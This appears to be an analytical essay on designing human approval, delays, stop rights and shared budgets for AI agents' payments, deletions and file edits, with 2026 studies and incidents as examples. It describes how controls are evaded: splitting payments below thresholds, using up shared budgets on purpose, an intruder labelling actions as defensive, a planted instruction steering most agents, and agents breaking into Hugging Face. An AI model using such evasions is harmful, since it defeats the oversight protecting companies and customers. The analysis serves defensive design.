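| Deletion, inattentive reviewers | 16 days | $1,970 |

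Even with the best length of delay, the deletion now does about four times as much harm as good, so the agent shouldn't be allowed to carry it out.

The second-signer test can show whether adding a signer is better than leaving her out, but not whether the two signers together are good enough. Suppose each signer stops only 13.6% of bad payments, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and refuses 3% of good ones. If they judge independently, the second signer still prevents $235 of losses at a cost of about $39. She passes the test easily because she refuses few good payments and the first signer has left her so many bad ones to find. But the two signers still leave an average loss of about $1,490 per payment, compared with $80 for two attentive signers.

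Making an agent ten times faster can weaken review as much as having inattentive reviewers. If the agent proposes 20 large payments a week, checking each one once takes a little over three hours. At 200 a week it takes 33 hours, so a reviewer with no extra time can give each payment only a tenth of the attention. Each hour of waiting also costs more if the agent sits idle. At $200 an hour and the lower detection rate, the best wait for the payment is zero, because the wait catches too little to justify its cost, even though the payment is as risky as before. Giving the agent other work while it waits avoids the cost of idling.

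If an agent becomes ten times faster, the number of payments should hardly increase, because the company still receives about as many bills. A sudden jump in payments is a reason to pause them and investigate. File edits probably will increase tenfold. Each edit is still too minor to review, but later edits build on earlier mistakes sooner, so the company needs to save versions more often.

### Approving the plan or the action

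*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. Suppose an agent plans to delete the records of customers who have been inactive for five years. It may count anyone who hasn't logged in as inactive, including customers who pay by standing order every month. A reviewer would probably notice this from ten randomly chosen records, but not from the plan.

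People are also too ready to trust plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, three of the six tasks came with flawed plans, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who couldn't edit plans trusted each flawed one. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed them through.

*Waypoint* is a tool that breaks a plan into separate assumptions, decisions and checks. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in it and one in an ordinary coding agent, and agents then carried out all the plans. The agents met 31 of the developers' 33 requests in Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in ordinary ones. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Six of the seven requests missed under ordinary plans were for safeguards (tests, final checks or delivery in stages). Reviewing and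 revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes in Waypoint and 8 in the ordinary agent.

*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that periodic reminders could help them keep to a plan. It also found that a poor plan did more harm than having no plan.

A person could approve a week's payments as one list of suppliers, amounts and account numbers, and ordinary software could block any payment by the agent that doesn't match it. She would then review one list instead of 20 requests. For the deletion, she should approve the exact set of records.

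### Choosing the second reviewer

The evidence that reviewers make the same mistakes is fairly strong, so the second person to sign off on a payment should check it against a different source. If the first signer reads the invoice that the agent supplies, the second could look up the supplier's account number in the signed contract. A fraudster who sent a convincing invoice would then have to tamper with the contract too.

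The case for choosing reviewers with different interests rests mainly on veto player theory. To review an AI's plan to delete records, for example, a company could choose the head of customer support as the reviewer, because she will have to answer the complaints if the deletion goes wrong. To keep her from using her veto to bargain, the company could ask her to name the records she objects to deleting and let a senior manager overrule her.

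File edits need only an automatic check, with a person available if the check repeatedly blocks actions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a classifier to check actions, and goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

### When nobody answers

Every approval system needs a rule for requests that nobody looks at. A simple test is to let an unseen action go ahead only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss:

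(1 − a)·B > a·L.

The file edit has a benefit of $19.60 and a loss of $2, so it can go ahead if nobody responds. The payment has a benefit of $990 and a loss of $2,000, and the deletion has a benefit of $495 and a loss of $20,000, so neither should go ahead unless someone approves it. The 7.8-hour wait for the payment assumed that someone would be looking at the request. If the company's logs show that nobody opened it, the payment shouldn't go out just because the time is up.

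*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends something similar. Low-risk actions run at once, high-risk ones wait for explicit approval, and for medium-risk ones the user is notified and has a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. That is enough for someone already watching the screen, but it is almost useless for anyone else, who would catch only about 4% of faults in that time even at a detection rate of five per hour.

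The test assumes that the only loss from refusing an action is the action's benefit, which isn't always true. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, although the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. More than 1,500 taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the local transport authority. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars blocked emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes.

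Waiting is a safe default for one car at a quiet junction, but it was dangerous when hundreds of cars did it at once. The event that triggered all the requests also made the stopped cars more harmful. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted in Fortune (2025), blamed Waymo's operations more than the cars' software. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

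### Quick to stop, slow to start

Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. The same reasoning suggests that one person acting alone should be able to stop an agent but not expand its powers. If a pause costs $500 and a bad payment costs $200,000, stopping the payment is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is bad exceeds 0.25%, so an employee who thinks the chance is only 1% should still stop it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, slows the expansion of an agent's powers by requiring a person to authorise any change that broadens its permissions.

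A right to stop is useless if nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A company should therefore tell employees in advance that it won't punish a mistaken stop, and practise stopping the agent.

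A sudden stop can do damage. It can injure people riding an escalator, and in a chemical plant it can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. Suppose a company's agent is moving customer records to a new system. Cutting its access between two records does no harm if it deletes each old record only after copying it. But if it deletes a batch before it finishes copying, a halt leaves the company with no version of the uncopied records. A better design copies and checks everything before deleting anything, so the agent can stop at any moment without losing records.

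A stop can also be much broader than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Perez notes that rules on stopping AI barely address this kind of gradual restart. Of the forty legal and policy documents he surveyed, only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained when a system may start again.

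### Splitting a large action into small ones

A rule that slows large payments gives an attacker a reason to make small ones. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour. Each is below the $5,000 threshold at which a second person must approve a payment, but together they total $24,000.

An AI system can break a limit without any bad intent. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. They also describe an insurance application with $210,000 of past losses, which passes a check that flags totals above $250,000. A document showing another $75,000 then arrives, and nobody repeats the check. Software should therefore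 recalculate the total immediately before an action becomes final.

When many agents can act together, the obvious safeguard is a limit on their total volume. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company that was willing to risk $250,000 a day and required each order to be below $50,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order met that requirement, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its daily limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget, which reserved money for each order's likely loss before the order went out, kept exposure at about half the limit. Halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked much less well, and exposure still reached 2.2 times the limit when losses were reported late.

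Mohammadi's analysis of public test records suggests that fifty agents could make the same mistake together. On average, one malicious instruction planted in a shared source led 84% of the agents that met it to take the same outside action.

A volume limit caps losses without detecting anything. In the simulation, an attacker who split $1.5 million into small orders got all of it past the individual checks and $459,000 of it past the shared budget. The budget let through only 14% of orders during the rush, and once it was used up, routine orders had to wait. An attacker could use it up on purpose to block routine orders. Separate budgets for each team reduce this problem. The budget also depends on sensible estimates of loss. When the event that triggered the orders also made money harder to recover, exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

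In the three-action example, the company could let agents pay out a total of $20,000 in any 24 hours without review, across all agents and recipients. A thief who split the $200,000 payment into fifty would then get at most $20,000 before a person had to approve more. The limit should cover the previous 24 hours instead of a calendar day, or the thief could take $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. Deletions need a similar limit on the number of records, because they can also be split into smaller batches. Someone could still spread the theft over several companies, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures between organisations can be beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

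### Rivals who don't wait

A company that makes its agents wait may lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Competitors will notice that figure, even though auto mode may account for only part of the difference because keen users may have switched to it first.

Most of that gain comes from routine work, which the three-action example does not slow. It adds friction only to a few payments and deletions, where a rival who skips it should lose money on average. Skipping the 7.8-hour wait saves about $156 per payment but adds about $1,960 in expected losses.

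The objection is stronger when bad outcomes are rare. A rival that made 50 permanent deletions with no checks would have a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, and for a while it would look better run. The objection is stronger still when other people bear the loss. If the company would pay only a tenth of the cost of a bad deletion, the wait that best serves it falls from 62 hours to 39. Careful companies can't solve either problem alone. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would address the problem of others bearing the loss, and setting the same minimum wait for all companies would address both.

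The people building the most advanced AI argue much the same about their own industry. Perez writes that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately pace the automation of AI research, and that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. Endorsing a common rule is much easier than obeying one. Perez also notes that the proposals address how fast companies develop AI but leave open who may stop a system already running.

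### Attacks that don't wait

A defender can't delay every action for hours while an intruder moves through the network in seconds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff and agents stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. A rule requiring defenders to identify the attacker first would have dangerously delayed their response.

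Defensive actions can be fast if they only restrict access and are easy to reverse. An agent could lock an account, disconnect a computer from the network or cancel a password at once, and a person would review the decision within the hour. Wiping the computer would still have to wait because it is hard to reverse. The exemption from delay should depend on what an action does rather than how the agent labels it, because an intruder who controls the agent can call any action defensive.

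Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an agent that has five minutes to deal with each alert on a telephone network. It fixes minor problems itself and passes serious ones to a person. This makes sense if serious alerts call for drastic repairs, but in a fast attack the worst cases would get the slowest response. The agent could instead isolate the affected equipment first and leave the repair to a person. Isolating equipment can be harmful if it carries emergency calls, so the company has to decide in advance which machines the agent may never cut off.

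### When a rule has outlived its purpose

Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was revising them to suit a much larger fleet. Nobody seems to have asked in time whether they still made sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

The second-signer test can show how much proof that would take. With the example's values, the payment's second signer is no longer worthwhile if fewer than about 0.3% of proposed payments are bad. To be 95% confident that the share is that low, the company would need to check roughly 1,000 payments in a row without finding a bad one, which would take about a year at 20 a week. For the deletion, the share would have to be below 0.017%, and the company would need almost 18,000 deletions in a row without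 a bad one. Few companies will ever have that much evidence, so most should keep the second signature on permanent deletions. The count would also have to restart after a major update to the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

An expiry date forces someone to look at this evidence. A rule on file edits should lapse unless a manager renews it, because an unnecessary rule does more harm there than a missing one. A rule on payments or deletions should stay in force until someone decides to end it, and the date should only trigger a review. Otherwise, a busy manager could remove the safeguard just by forgetting to renew it.

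Companies also need to watch for approval requirements that disappear early. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code users who work from the command line had added rules letting some commands run without approval, and Anthropic found the share rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Users probably added most of these rules to stop a single annoying approval request. But nearly as many users had a rule broad enough to let an agent run almost any program, so a company's official policy could still require approval even though very few actions needed it in practice.
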